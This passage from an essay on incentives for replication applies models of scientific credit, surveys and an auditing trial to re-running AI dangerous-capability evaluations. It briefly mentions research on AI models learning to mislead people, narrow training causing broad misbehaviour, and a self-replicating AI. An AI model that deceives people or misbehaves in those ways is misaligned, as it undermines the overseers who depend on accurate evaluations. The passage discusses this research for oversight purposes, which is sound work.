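Romero's objection matters more for replication. Strevens's argument works only if the first team's finding is correct. If the finding was a fluke, a team that repeats the work contributes a great deal but gets almost no credit under the priority rule. Peer review doesn't solve this, because reviewers read a paper without repeating the experiment. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. Two editors and four reviewers had examined the paper, and Romero notes that it met the methodological standards of its field.

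### Why scientists publish too soon

Credit also affects how carefully scientists do original work. Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, models a scientist who has to decide how long to work on a study before publishing it. The scientist picks *p*, the probability that the result will hold up, and works until the evidence reaches that level. Heesen makes six assumptions:

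- A higher *p* takes longer.
- Each further increase takes more time than the last, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes longer than going from 0.7 to 0.8.
- Nobody can reach certainty.
- Reviewers accept some wrong results, and they accept at least some correct ones.
- Correct results earn credit and benefit society.
- Credit for correct results is proportional to their social value, but wrong results earn more credit than they are worth to society.

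Let λ(*p*) be the number of studies the scientist completes per year. Reviewers accept a correct result with probability *β* and a wrong one with probability *α*, and the two kinds of paper earn *A* and *E* units of credit. The scientist's expected credit per year is then

λ(*p*) × [*βpA* + *α*(1 − *p*)*E*].

The benefit to society has the same form, with social values in place of *A* and *E*. Heesen proves that the *p* that earns the most credit is never higher than the *p* that is best for society, and is lower except in unusual cases.

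An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the gap can be. It uses Heesen's illustrative function, λ(*p*) = 1 − *p*², and assumes that reviewers accept 80% of correct results and 40% of wrong ones. A correct result is worth 1 unit to both the scientist and society, while a wrong one is worth 0.5 to the scientist and −0.5 to society. The scientist does best by publishing when the result has a 48% chance of holding up. Society would prefer 65%, even though the scientist would then complete about a quarter fewer studies. Society would not want 100%, because the scientist would never finish a study.

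The gap disappears if reviewers never accept a wrong result, but stricter reviewers would probably reject more correct results too. Abolishing peer review wouldn't help, because readers would still have to judge new work quickly. This is relevant to AI evaluators because they publish many of their results on their own websites.

Heesen's model has no replicators, so it explains why there are errors but not why so few people look for them. Replication enters only through the definition of a result that holds up, and a result that nobody tries to reproduce also counts as holding up. A careless result is therefore likely to hold up in a field with hardly any replication, which gives scientists even less reason to take their time.

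### What happens when careless laboratories spread

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) includes replication in a simulation of 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, 10% of which are true. No laboratory cheats or responds to incentives. Methods spread because successful laboratories train the people who start new ones.

Each laboratory has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. At each time step a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀*e*. If it detects true effects with probability *W*, its false-positive rate is *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). A positive result on a new hypothesis is always publishable and a negative one never is.

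With *W* fixed at 0.8, these formulas give the following output for a laboratory that does only original work:

| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one, mostly because false positives are publishable.

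After each step, the simulation closes the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory, which inherits its parent's methods with occasional small changes. Over a million steps, effort falls towards the minimum.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model on generous terms. Every replication was publishable and earned 0.5 units, compared with 1 for a new finding. A laboratory gained 0.1 units if someone replicated its finding and lost 100 if a replication failed. Replication started at 1% of studies and could become more or less common, like any other laboratory practice. It rose to only about 8%, and laboratories' effort still collapsed.

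The formulas show why replication didn't spread further. For a careful laboratory, a study of a new hypothesis has a 12.5% chance of producing a paper, so a guaranteed credit of 0.5 for a replication is worth four times as much. But as effort falls, false positives raise the expected credit from new work. Below an effort of about 3.6, a study of a new hypothesis is more likely than not to give a positive result, so its expected credit exceeds 0.5 if we ignore the risk of the penalty.

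Smaldino and McElreath also forced laboratories to spend 25% or 50% of their studies on replication. Effort fell more slowly but still ended up near the minimum. Frequent replication could make careful laboratories better off on average, but new laboratories are founded by those with the highest total payoffs. These are the few, out of many careless laboratories, that publish a lot and never get caught.

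Careless replication adds to the problem, because the laboratories that replicate findings are the same ones that do the original work, and they use the same methods. At minimum effort, a replication gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 67% of false ones, so the penalty falls almost equally on good and bad work.

The result depends partly on the rule that only the top laboratory in each draw reproduces. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real careers also depend on the quality of a scientist's work and the respect of colleagues. They have some evidence that poor methods persist. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011, studies had an average 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no sign of improvement.

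Replication failed to keep laboratories careful, but it can still correct individual results. This matters to someone deciding whether to release a model, who mainly needs to know whether one particular result is right. With the careful laboratory's error rates, a new positive finding has a 64% chance of being true, and one independent confirmation raises this to 97%. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2018), by the same two researchers, found that repeated replication gradually separates true hypotheses from false ones, though less efficiently when the replications are poor.

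### Many users and no buyer

A published replication is a public good, because anyone can use it and the people who produced it can't charge for it. New discoveries are public goods too, but the priority rule gives scientists a reason to produce them by crediting whoever makes the discovery first. Replicators get much less credit for their work.

Suppose that 40 organisations, such as insurers, government departments and large customers, would each gain $2,000 from learning whether a developer's cyber score is right, and that a re-run costs $20,000. Together they would gain $80,000, but none would gain enough to pay for the re-run alone. Each would also prefer to let the others pay and then read the result.

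Communities sometimes overcome such problems by rewarding people who contribute and punishing those who don't. Smaldino and McElreath doubt that this would be enough in science. Careful work produces knowledge that benefits everyone, so that knowledge doesn't give careful scientists an advantage when they compete for jobs.

The argument is weaker if one user would gain enough to pay for the whole re-run. A government that would have to respond to a major cyberattack might easily gain more than $20,000 from checking the score. The public-good problem can explain why rival companies and universities don't pay, but not why governments, which exist partly to fund public goods, publish so few replications.

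### Overturn bias

In *How to Make Replication the Norm*, Gertler, Galiani and Mauricio Romero argue that replication is rare because the system turns original authors and replicators into antagonists, not necessarily because funds are lacking. Replicators have little to publish unless they contradict the original result. This creates overturn bias, a motive to look for faults or to claim them on thin evidence. Authors who expect this have good reason to be unhelpful when a replicator asks for their data and code. In AI testing, the developer controls the model snapshot and often the tasks, so a reluctant developer can prevent a re-run.

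Overturn bias may do little damage if replicators do honest work but publish only the results that contradict the original finding. McElreath and Smaldino found that suppressing confirmations often does no harm and can even make the published record more accurate, whereas suppressing contradictions makes it less accurate. Many new findings are false, and published contradictions weed them out.

If the bias affects the replication itself, contradictions lose much of their value. In another invented case, 15% of original scores are wrong. An honest replicator contradicts 90% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones, so a contradiction means a 76% chance that the original was wrong. A replicator who tries different settings until something disagrees might contradict 95% of the wrong scores and 30% of the right ones, which lowers that chance to 36%. This is still more than double the initial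 15%, which agrees with the theoretical conclusion of Maniadis, Tufano and List in *To Replicate or Not To Replicate?* that even biased replications are important. A confirmation from the second replicator is especially reassuring, because someone looked hard for a fault and didn't find one.

In dangerous-capability evaluations, the effect of a replicator's bias toward overturning results depends on the original score. If the score was low, overturning it produces a warning, so the bias leads toward caution. Overturning an alarming score reassures people, as when AISLE argued that small models could do much of what had made Claude Mythos Preview seem exceptional. A biased replicator could therefore help persuade people that a dangerous model is safe.

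### Specialists, or only the findings that matter

Felipe Romero thinks that science needs people whose job is replication. Romero, in *Who Should Do Replication Labor?*, sets three requirements. Replicators should have no stake in the outcome, several of them should test the same finding, and the work should support a career. Romero compares five groups who could do it:

| Who replicates | Main difficulties |
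|---|---|
| The original researchers, before publishing | They want the result to hold. Bem had repeated his own work. |
| Researchers who want to build on the finding | They also want it to hold, and have little reason to publish a failure. |
| Students | It delays their own research, and original authors may question their competence. |
| Groups of laboratories | They share the credit among many people (51 authors on one project), and interest may fade once such projects are no longer new. |
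| Specialist replicators | Universities and funders would have to create and pay for the posts. |

Romero prefers specialist replicators. Their pay and promotion would depend on the quality of their checks, whatever the results, and they would have the same salaries and job security as other researchers. Romero compares them to software testers and food-safety auditors, whose work many people find dull but society pays for. Romero argues that if original researchers and replicators competed under the same rules, demand for novelty would crowd out replication again.

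This proposal avoids one problem in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, where the laboratories checking the work were as careless as the ones that produced it. Specialists could keep their own standards even if other laboratories were careless. But the quality of their work is hard to judge, and if universities only counted completed replications, specialists would have the same incentive to rush. Romero does not estimate the costs and benefits quantitatively, leaving that to future work.

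In *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020) are more concerned with avoiding unnecessary replications. They simulate 100 experiments in a field where 9% of the possible effects are real. Under one policy, researchers replicate every significant result before publishing it. Under the other, they publish at once and the community replicates only the findings that interest it. The simulation gives each finding a random citation count from a distribution like psychology's, and a finding usually has to be in the top 10% to count as interesting.

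Replicating every significant result before publication identifies about as many real and interesting effects as publishing first and replicating only the interesting results, but it takes more experiments. With 80% power, the first round produces about 0.8 × 9 + 0.05 × 91 = 11.75 significant results. Replicating all of them takes around ten more experiments than replicating only the interesting ones, or about 10% of the total effort. The extra effort rises to nearly 40% when a good theory guides the search, because more results are significant, and to 50% or more when researchers also replicate well-supported findings of no effect. Waiting until after publication loses its advantage only if every finding is equally interesting.

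The blog Replication Index objected to the title of Lewandowsky and Oberauer's *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020). Its post, *Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020), found it surprising that a field could be robust if only a quarter of its results replicate. But Lewandowsky and Oberauer want journals to label unreplicated results provisional and ban citation and media coverage of them for a period such as a year. Researchers who confirm a provisional finding would become co-authors, and those who contradict it would get a public acknowledgement that others can cite. Co-authorship is probably worth more than an acknowledgement, so this scheme might replace the bias towards overturning results with a bias towards confirming them.

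The simulation also leaves out incentives. Its simulated community automatically replicates whatever interests it, and no laboratory considers whether its time would be better spent on something new. The simulation therefore supports a view about which findings to replicate, while Romero's proposal is about who should replicate them. The two are compatible, and Romero also wants specialists to concentrate on influential or socially important findings that nobody has tested well.

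Lewandowsky and Oberauer's policy suits dangerous-capability evaluations poorly for two reasons. Interest is a poor guide to which results need replication, because a low score caused by weak elicitation may attract no attention. Their model also includes the cost of experiments but not the harm from acting on a wrong result before someone checks it. They recognise that such harm is a serious concern for clinical trials.

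A rough calculation, which ignores real effects that fail to replicate by chance, shows how much this second omission matters. About 4.5 of the 11.75 significant results are false, and replicating every significant result catches about 4.3 of the false ones, or one for every 2.7 replications. If people act on results as soon as they appear, replicating them all first is worthwhile whenever acting on a false result does more harm than the cost of about 2.7 replications. The harm from releasing a model that could enable a major cyberattack would far exceed that cost.

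### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher can spend a few months on a new benchmark or the same time on re-running someone else's evaluation. The benchmark has a 50% chance of success, which would bring 10 units of credit, so its expected value is 5. The re-run has an 85% chance of confirming the original score, worth 0.5 units, and a 15% chance of overturning it, worth 6:

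0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 6 = 0.425 + 0.9 = 1.325.

The benchmark is worth almost four times as much as the re-run, and about two thirds of the re-run's value comes from the chance of overturning the score.

A higher error rate wouldn't easily change the choice. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* discusses a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues in which 55.1% of 274 claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicated. If AI evaluations failed to replicate as often as those claims, the re-run would be worth about 3 units, still less than the benchmark. The re-run would need an 82% chance of overturning the original result to be worth as much as the benchmark.

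A funder can close the gap of 3.675 units in several ways that cost the same on average:

| Payment | Researcher gets for confirming | Researcher gets for overturning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3.675 for every re-run | 4.175 | 9.675 | 5.5 |
| 24.5 for overturning | 0.5 | 30.5 | 30 |
| 4.32 for confirming | 4.82 | 6 | 1.18 |

The bonus for overturning a result makes re-runs attractive but gives the researcher a strong reason to find fault. Suppose a researcher exposed for making a false accusation would lose 20 units of reputation. With the fixed payment, a 28% chance of exposure is enough to make a false accusation unprofitable. With the bonus, the researcher would gain 30 units, so a false accusation would be profitable even if exposure were certain, unless the funder could take the money back.

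The fixed payment leaves the overturn bias in place, since a contradiction still attracts more attention than a confirmation. Paying extra for confirmations would almost remove the bias, but a lazy researcher could then confirm the score without running anything, and nobody would be surprised by the result. A funder who paid this way would need back-checks, in which someone else repeats a random selection of the re-runs. Experiments with paid checking give some evidence on how such schemes work.

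If a re-run takes less than about 27% of the time needed to build the benchmark, it earns more credit per week than building the benchmark does, even without a payment. This is plausible for some AI tests, since Zero Energy took five months to build and METR needs at least a week or two to run its evaluation. On those figures, evaluators who care about credit should already be doing re-runs.

Researchers may be avoiding replication because arranging access takes so long, or because they expect the developer to block publication. If the developer blocked every contradiction and allowed every confirmation, the expected credit would fall from 1.325 to 0.425. If these are the reasons, better access and a right to publish might increase replication more than a payment would.

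### What the re-run is worth to a regulator

A regulator values the same re-run differently because it cares about the release decision. Suppose the developer has reported a score below its threshold, and one in five overturned scores would change the decision to release. If the re-run has a 0.15 chance of overturning the score, it has a 0.15 × 0.2 = 3% chance of catching a wrong release. If a wrong release would do society 1,000 units of harm, the re-run is worth 30 units to the regulator, about eight times the payment of 3.675.

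If a replicator charges $20,000 and three re-runs in 100 change the release decision, a re-run is worth buying whenever a wrong release would do more than about $670,000 of harm. A researcher gains very little from confirming a result, but the regulator has to pay for the 97 re-runs that change nothing to get the three that do.

The value of a replication depends on its timing. Jordan Dworkin has modelled when funding replications does more good than funding new research. Stuart reports in *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication* that Dworkin favours replicating new studies, because the attention a paper gets changes over time. The case for replicating quickly is much stronger with AI models, since re-running an evaluation can change the release decision only if the re-run finishes before that decision is made.

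A regulator might also tolerate more overturn bias than a journal should. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, a false alarm is a loss of about 53 units. Suppose a bonus for overturning led replicators to reverse 10% of correct release decisions. The loss from false alarms would average about 5 units per re-run, well below the 30 units gained from catching wrong releases. But roughly three in four alarms would be false, and developers and officials would probably start to ignore them.

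### How well the models fit AI evaluators

The priority rule fits capability evaluations reasonably well. A new benchmark is credited to its creator and becomes more valuable as others use it, and the Fudan team promoted its work as the first self-replicating AI. How many citations scientists receive for replications is an empirical question, but citations are probably a minor concern for most evaluation organisations, which depend on contracts, grants or government budgets.

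Overturn bias may reverse when the developer pays the contractor. Suppose that contradicting the client still brings 6 units of credit but loses future contracts worth 8. The expected value of the re-run falls to 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × (6 − 8) = 0.125, and the contractor does better by confirming the score. A regulator or an industry fund could remove this incentive if it chose the contractor in place of the developer.

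Smaldino and McElreath's model also needs adapting, because careless laboratories in their simulation prosper by producing false positives, while in a dangerous-capability evaluation the mistake that helps the developer is a false negative, since a low score allows it to release its AI model. An evaluator who puts less effort into elicitation finishes sooner, charges less and is more likely to report a low score. If developers kept hiring the cheapest and quickest firms, weak elicitation could spread without anyone intending to mislead. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require records of how much effort evaluators made and which were hired again.

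Staff at a government institute or a grant-funded nonprofit are closer to Romero's specialists, because their salaries don't depend on whether they confirm or overturn a score. But their managers and funders decide how they use their time. Smaldino and McElreath note that funders may expect "deliverables", such as published papers, and a new benchmark is easier to present as a deliverable than a confirmed score. An institute could change this without altering anyone's pay by making re-runs part of some employees' jobs and judging them on the quality of that work.

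## Citation counts and surveys: what replicators receive

The models above assume that replication earns researchers little credit. That assumption can be checked against publication counts, citation records and surveys, at least for university research, where such records exist.

### How often journals publish replications

Martin and Clarke (2017), in *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?*, cite a finding by Makel and colleagues that only 1% of studies in the 100 psychology journals with the highest five-year impact factors were replications. Martin and Clarke also cite a much smaller sample, in which 33 of 42 papers from three 1993 issues of a leading social psychology journal were replications. That count included "conceptual" replications, which test the same idea by different methods, much as a simulated network and a set of capture-the-flag tasks both test hacking ability. Any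 replication rate depends heavily on whether it includes conceptual replications.

Computing education allows a cleaner comparison over time because two teams applied the same method to the same five journals and conferences. Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research*, searched the full text of papers for words beginning with "replicat", then read the 645 matches to find the real replications.

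| | 2009–2018 (earlier team) | 2019–2025 (Garcia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 2,269 | 2,516 |
| Replications | 54 (2.4%) | 63 (2.5%) |
| With an author of the original study | 18 | 35 |
| By other people | 36 (1.6%) | 28 (1.1%) |

The overall replication rate hardly changed, even though one of the journals ran a special issue on replication in 2022. Researchers repeating their own studies now account for more than half of the replications, and the rate of independent replication fell, although the drop is small enough to be due to chance. Independence also seems to affect the results. The replication confirmed the original in 29 of 35 cases when the two shared an author, but in only 17 of 28 when they didn't. Original authors may know details that aren't in the paper, or they may be more inclined to see agreement.

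The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because when Garcia and colleagues asked researchers for replications those researchers had written, 4 of the 19 papers received did not contain the word "replication".

Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) note in *Do Economists Replicate?* that economics journals increasingly require authors to supply data and code with their papers. This should make reanalysis easier, but replication is still attractive only if somebody notices the result.

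### Who cites the replication

The *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, publishes some replications as comments on the original papers. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025) examined the comments from 2010 to 2020 and found that other researchers barely cite them. They also surveyed the replicators and the original authors, who often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood.

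This suggests that the worked example above set the replicator's credit for a contradiction too high, at 6 units. If a contradiction is worth only 1 unit, the expected credit from a re-run falls from 1.325 to 0.575. But an economist can list a comment in a leading journal as a publication when applying for a job, so citations understate its value.

Psychologists cite replications almost as rarely. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) tracked citations to 98 articles published in selective journals in 2008, which other researchers tried to replicate in work published in 2015. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. At that rate, replicating a study that gets 24 citations a year would bring the replicator less than one citation a year from articles that cite the original. However, the replications were all part of one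 large project, which researchers may have cited for its overall success rate without mentioning any particular study.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, collected about 2,460 citations of 34 papers whose findings had failed to replicate, all from after the failures became public. Of the 83% they could read and classify, only 12% acknowledged the failure. This is higher than von Hippel's figure partly because it covers only failed replications, which later authors have more reason to mention than successful ones.

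### What happens to the original

A replicator might not mind going uncited if the replication changed what other people relied on. Here the evidence is mixed:

- **Von Hippel** found that failed replications reduced citations of the originals by 5% to 9% relative to successful ones, which was not significantly different from zero.
- **Schafmeister** studied 95 replications from the same psychology project. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (2021) reports little sign that citations adjusted.
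- **Ankel-Peters and colleagues** found no effect on the original economics papers, even when a comment had identified substantive problems.
- **Clark and colleagues** found a clear decline. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations of 228 papers before and after a failed replication and estimated an average drop of 14%, from about 24 citations a year to 21.

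The psychology results conflict less than they seem to. The first two studies used nearly the same replications, so they aren't independent evidence. They also had few failures to work with, since only about 60 of the project's 100 replications failed. Clark and colleagues calculated that their method would need about 100 failed papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the immediate drop. The smaller studies could easily have missed a real fall of around 10%.

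Clark and colleagues compared each paper's citations after the failed replication with its own earlier trend, adjusting for how citations normally rise and fall with age. This avoids comparing famous papers with obscure ones, but something else around the same time, such as wider criticism of the paper's methods, may have reduced its citations. The decline grew over the years. A correction this slow would be nearly useless for an AI evaluation, because the developer would have replaced the model long before people stopped relying on the wrong score.

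### Whether reliable papers earn more citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that less reliable papers attracted more citations, so citations do not give researchers a reason to do careful original work. They counted citations up to the end of 2019 for 80 papers from three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and social science in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that replicated had 153 fewer citations on average than papers that did not, or about 16 fewer a year. The gap did not close after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may hold interesting results to a lower standard, although they could not test this directly.

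Raff (2022) reanalysed the data in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* and disagreed. None of Raff's six initial regressions showed that papers that failed to replicate get more citations. There was no significant relationship using citation counts from Google Scholar, and using counts from Semantic Scholar, the papers that replicated were cited more.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from different samples. Raff found 139 papers in the data and could not work out how the original analysis had arrived at 80, even with help from Serra-Garcia and Gneezy. The original analysis appears to have included only those psychology papers on which experts had bet about replication. Its 80 papers would then be 41 from psychology, 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Adding the same 39 economics, *Nature* and *Science* papers to all 100 in the psychology project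 gives exactly 139. If this is right, Raff tested 59 extra psychology papers, and the two results contradict each other less directly than they appear to.

Raff also objects to the statistical model, a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean. Here the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. The objection is weaker than those numbers make it look, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which allow for extra variation. They also adjusted for differences between the three projects, while Raff's initial regressions apparently pooled all three.

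Raff's final model, which estimates citations year by year and treats each field separately, is more convincing. With both databases, it showed no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. Raff did find a positive relationship in medicine and in machine learning, the field closest to AI evaluation. The machine-learning data came from Raff's earlier attempts to reimplement 255 papers from their descriptions. Papers that Raff could reproduce had higher citation rates, and so did papers that came with code.

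A similar result appears in systems biology, where researchers build computer models of living cells. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 received 3.4 more citations on average than the others, or about 30% more.

None of this shows that reproducibility causes the extra citations. Raff chose many of the machine-learning papers out of personal interest, and a well-resourced team may write both clearer papers and more popular ones. Even if the effect is real, the original author gets the reward. An evaluator could reasonably conclude from these studies that it's worth publishing a benchmark with clean code and better to leave the re-running to others.

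### What editors and researchers report

Citation counts miss replications that were never published. Surveys give some idea of why they weren't, although the surveys of editors are old. *Scientific Utopia* (Nosek, Spies and Motyl, 2012) cites a 1990 survey in which 94% of journal editors agreed that their policies did not list replications as research they encouraged. Some editors called replications "not newsworthy" or a "waste of space". In a survey that Martin and Clarke cite, reviewers were more evenly divided, with 54% preferring new findings.

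Nosek and colleagues also describe how two of them lost a likely publication by replicating their own result. In an experiment with 1,979 participants, political extremists seemed to perceive shades of grey less accurately than moderates did. The result was striking enough to help Motyl, who was about to look for a job. Before submitting it, they ran the experiment again with 1,300 people, enough to give a 99.5% chance of detecting the original effect, and the effect vanished. They did not publish the finding, though they probably could have if they had skipped the second experiment.

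A more recent survey, by Garcia and colleagues in 2026, covered actual submissions. Of the 116 computing education researchers who responded, 53 said they had tried out published work in their own classrooms, which the survey counted as replication. Of those 53, 29 gave numbers. Their averages imply about 77 replications, of which they submitted 57 and published 47.

Roughly four in five submissions succeeded, which doesn't fit the common complaint that replications are almost impossible to publish. But twice as many replications dropped out before submission as after it. Researchers may submit only the ones they expect a journal to accept, and those who have had some success may be more willing to answer a survey about replication. An earlier survey of 73 researchers in the same field, from 2016, found less success, with 18% having published a replication and 19% having tried and failed.

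When Garcia and colleagues asked why the field doesn't do more replication, 58% of those who commented mentioned the preference for novelty. About a quarter mentioned a lack of recognition from other researchers, and a fifth mentioned hiring, promotion or similar career concerns. One respondent described replication as "equal work with low probability of publication". Another said that when a replication confirms a finding, the credit tends to go to whoever designed the original study.

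The survey also complicates the theory of overturn bias, which predicts that contradictions are easier to publish than confirmations. Several respondents worried that a contradictory result would make enemies or look like an insult to the original authors. The published record in their field fits this worry better than the theory, since more than 70% of the 63 replications confirmed the original finding. In a small community where the original authors may review your next paper, confirming their work could be the safer choice. AI evaluators also work in a small community and may feel the same pressure.

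Software engineering researchers have similar complaints. In *From Papers to Progress*, Cusati and Brown (2026) analysed comments from a survey conducted before a major conference. It covered 280 researchers, most with at least ten years' experience. One described replication as "thankless volunteer work" and thought it unsustainable without proper incentives. Another wrote that the field is reluctant to accept replication papers. Cusati and Brown don't report how many respondents shared these views.

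They also cite an attempt to get 131 published software tools working again, which took thousands of hours and got 76 of them to run. A replicator who has to make such repairs has spent much of the budget before having a result to publish.

### Testimony from AI safety researchers

AI safety has no comparable surveys, only first-hand accounts, mostly from online discussions. The writers are self-selected, and some want funding for replication, so their accounts can describe what the work is like but can't establish how common any experience is.

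One researcher who rebuilt the code of earlier papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, said the work was very time-consuming and often not much rewarded. It was worthwhile in that case because the researcher could reuse the code in a software library they were writing anyway. The researcher also thought that many AI safety papers contain important bugs that nobody notices.

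Estimates of how long a replication takes vary a lot. A student who had tried to reproduce several well-received papers thought 10 to 25 hours was enough to judge how solid a paper was. A team that had tried to build on a paper about models learning to mislead people replied that it had taken them far longer. The student then explained that the estimate left out writing up the result, checking facts and corresponding with the original authors. That work is what makes a private check usable by other people.

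Some replications are never written up as papers. One researcher repeated a well-known experiment on how narrow training can make a model misbehave more broadly, removed some of the training examples, and still found the effect. The only public record was a comment on social media. Replication in AI safety may therefore be more common than published papers suggest, as in computing education.

Second Look Research describes similar incentives from its own experience. It says re-running old experiments on new models is unlikely to lead to a full publication, so the most sought-after researchers have better uses for their time. It therefore plans to give the work to an undergraduate, for whom a modest result is still a useful start.

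One person who routinely sets up the code from AI safety papers reports that authors usually reply within two weeks and are glad of the interest. This is a friendlier response than the computing education researchers feared, but asking for help with code is less threatening than announcing that a result is wrong.

### Whether scrutiny comes anyway

Low rewards matter less if important results get checked regardless. A reader of *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the plan for a replication team that apparently became Second Look Research, objected that critics will examine a finding once enough people rely on it, as they did with METR's graph of time horizons. The team's founder replied that waiting until everyone depends on a result is bad practice, and that the team wanted to catch problems before other researchers had built on the work.

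Medicine provides a partial test. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies that met its criteria and found an eligible replication for only 24, even though these were among the most prominent studies in a field where mistakes can kill people. Some of the other 65 may have had replications that were too different to qualify, or criticism that involved no new data. The result also counts against the assumption in Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulation that researchers will replicate whatever interests them.

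When scrutiny comes, it can be very late. The typical paper in Clark and colleagues' sample appeared in 2007 and failed to replicate in 2017. AI researchers work much faster, but a release decision may be only weeks away. People can also criticise a graph without re-running any of the tests behind it, so the METR example is less reassuring than it sounds.

Another reader pressed the founder for a recent case in which an early replication would have saved more effort than it took. The founder named a paper on adversarial training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which later admitted that parts of the write-up had been misleading. The case shows that a flawed result can circulate for a while, but it is weak evidence that the field needed outside replicators, because Redwood corrected the paper itself.

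Another objection is that AI companies already replicate the results that matter to them, since a company that wants to use a new safety technique will presumably test whether it works. The founder of the replication team doubted that this happens much, but conceded that outsiders can't know. The founder also pointed out that private checks don't help anyone outside the company, and thought that safety researchers inside companies had better uses for their time than discovering that a published method doesn't work.

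The objection is plausible for safety techniques, because a company that adopts a useless one wastes its own money. But a developer with a reassuring score on a dangerous-capability evaluation has nothing to adopt and little reason to recheck the score, so the objection is much less plausible there.

Data could settle both disputes. For the first, someone would need to list the most influential evaluation results as they come out, before anyone knows which will prove controversial, and record when an independent party first re-runs each one. The objection would be right if most were re-run within a month or two, but if the clinical pattern held, around three quarters would still not have been re-run years later. For the second, developers could publish how many outside results they had tried to reproduce and how often they got a different answer, without revealing anything about the models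 or the tests.

### Careers and income

None of these studies measured what happens to the careers or income of people who replicate AI evaluations. Raff and colleagues comment that very few papers have studied incentives for rigour in machine learning. Of the 101 papers on scientific rigour that they classified, 13.9% were mainly about incentives and the research process, and many of those measured things like how often researchers share code.

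Citation data can't fill this gap, because citations matter little to most evaluation organisations. The most useful record would show whether developers hire a firm again after it contradicts one of their scores. Suppose 80% of firms normally keep a client, and contradicting the client lowers this to 60%. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 80 contracts with a contradiction and 80 without. With so few published re-runs of developers' evaluations, there may not be 80 contradictions to study. Confidential interviews with evaluators, including those who decided not to re-run a test, would be a more realistic start.

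## Programmes and field experiments that pay for checking

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used to risk losing a client if they reported bad news about it, and AI evaluators paid by developers face the same problem. A randomised trial measured what the auditors did when their income no longer depended on the companies they checked. The trial is stronger evidence than the record of programmes that reward researchers for checking one another's work, because few of those programmes have a comparison group.

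### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit in three different seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Before the trial, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Safeguards limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

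*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on about half of 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. It changed four things:

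- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

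Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
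|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, though the table shows that some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, where someone other than the plant paid them, than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the trial.

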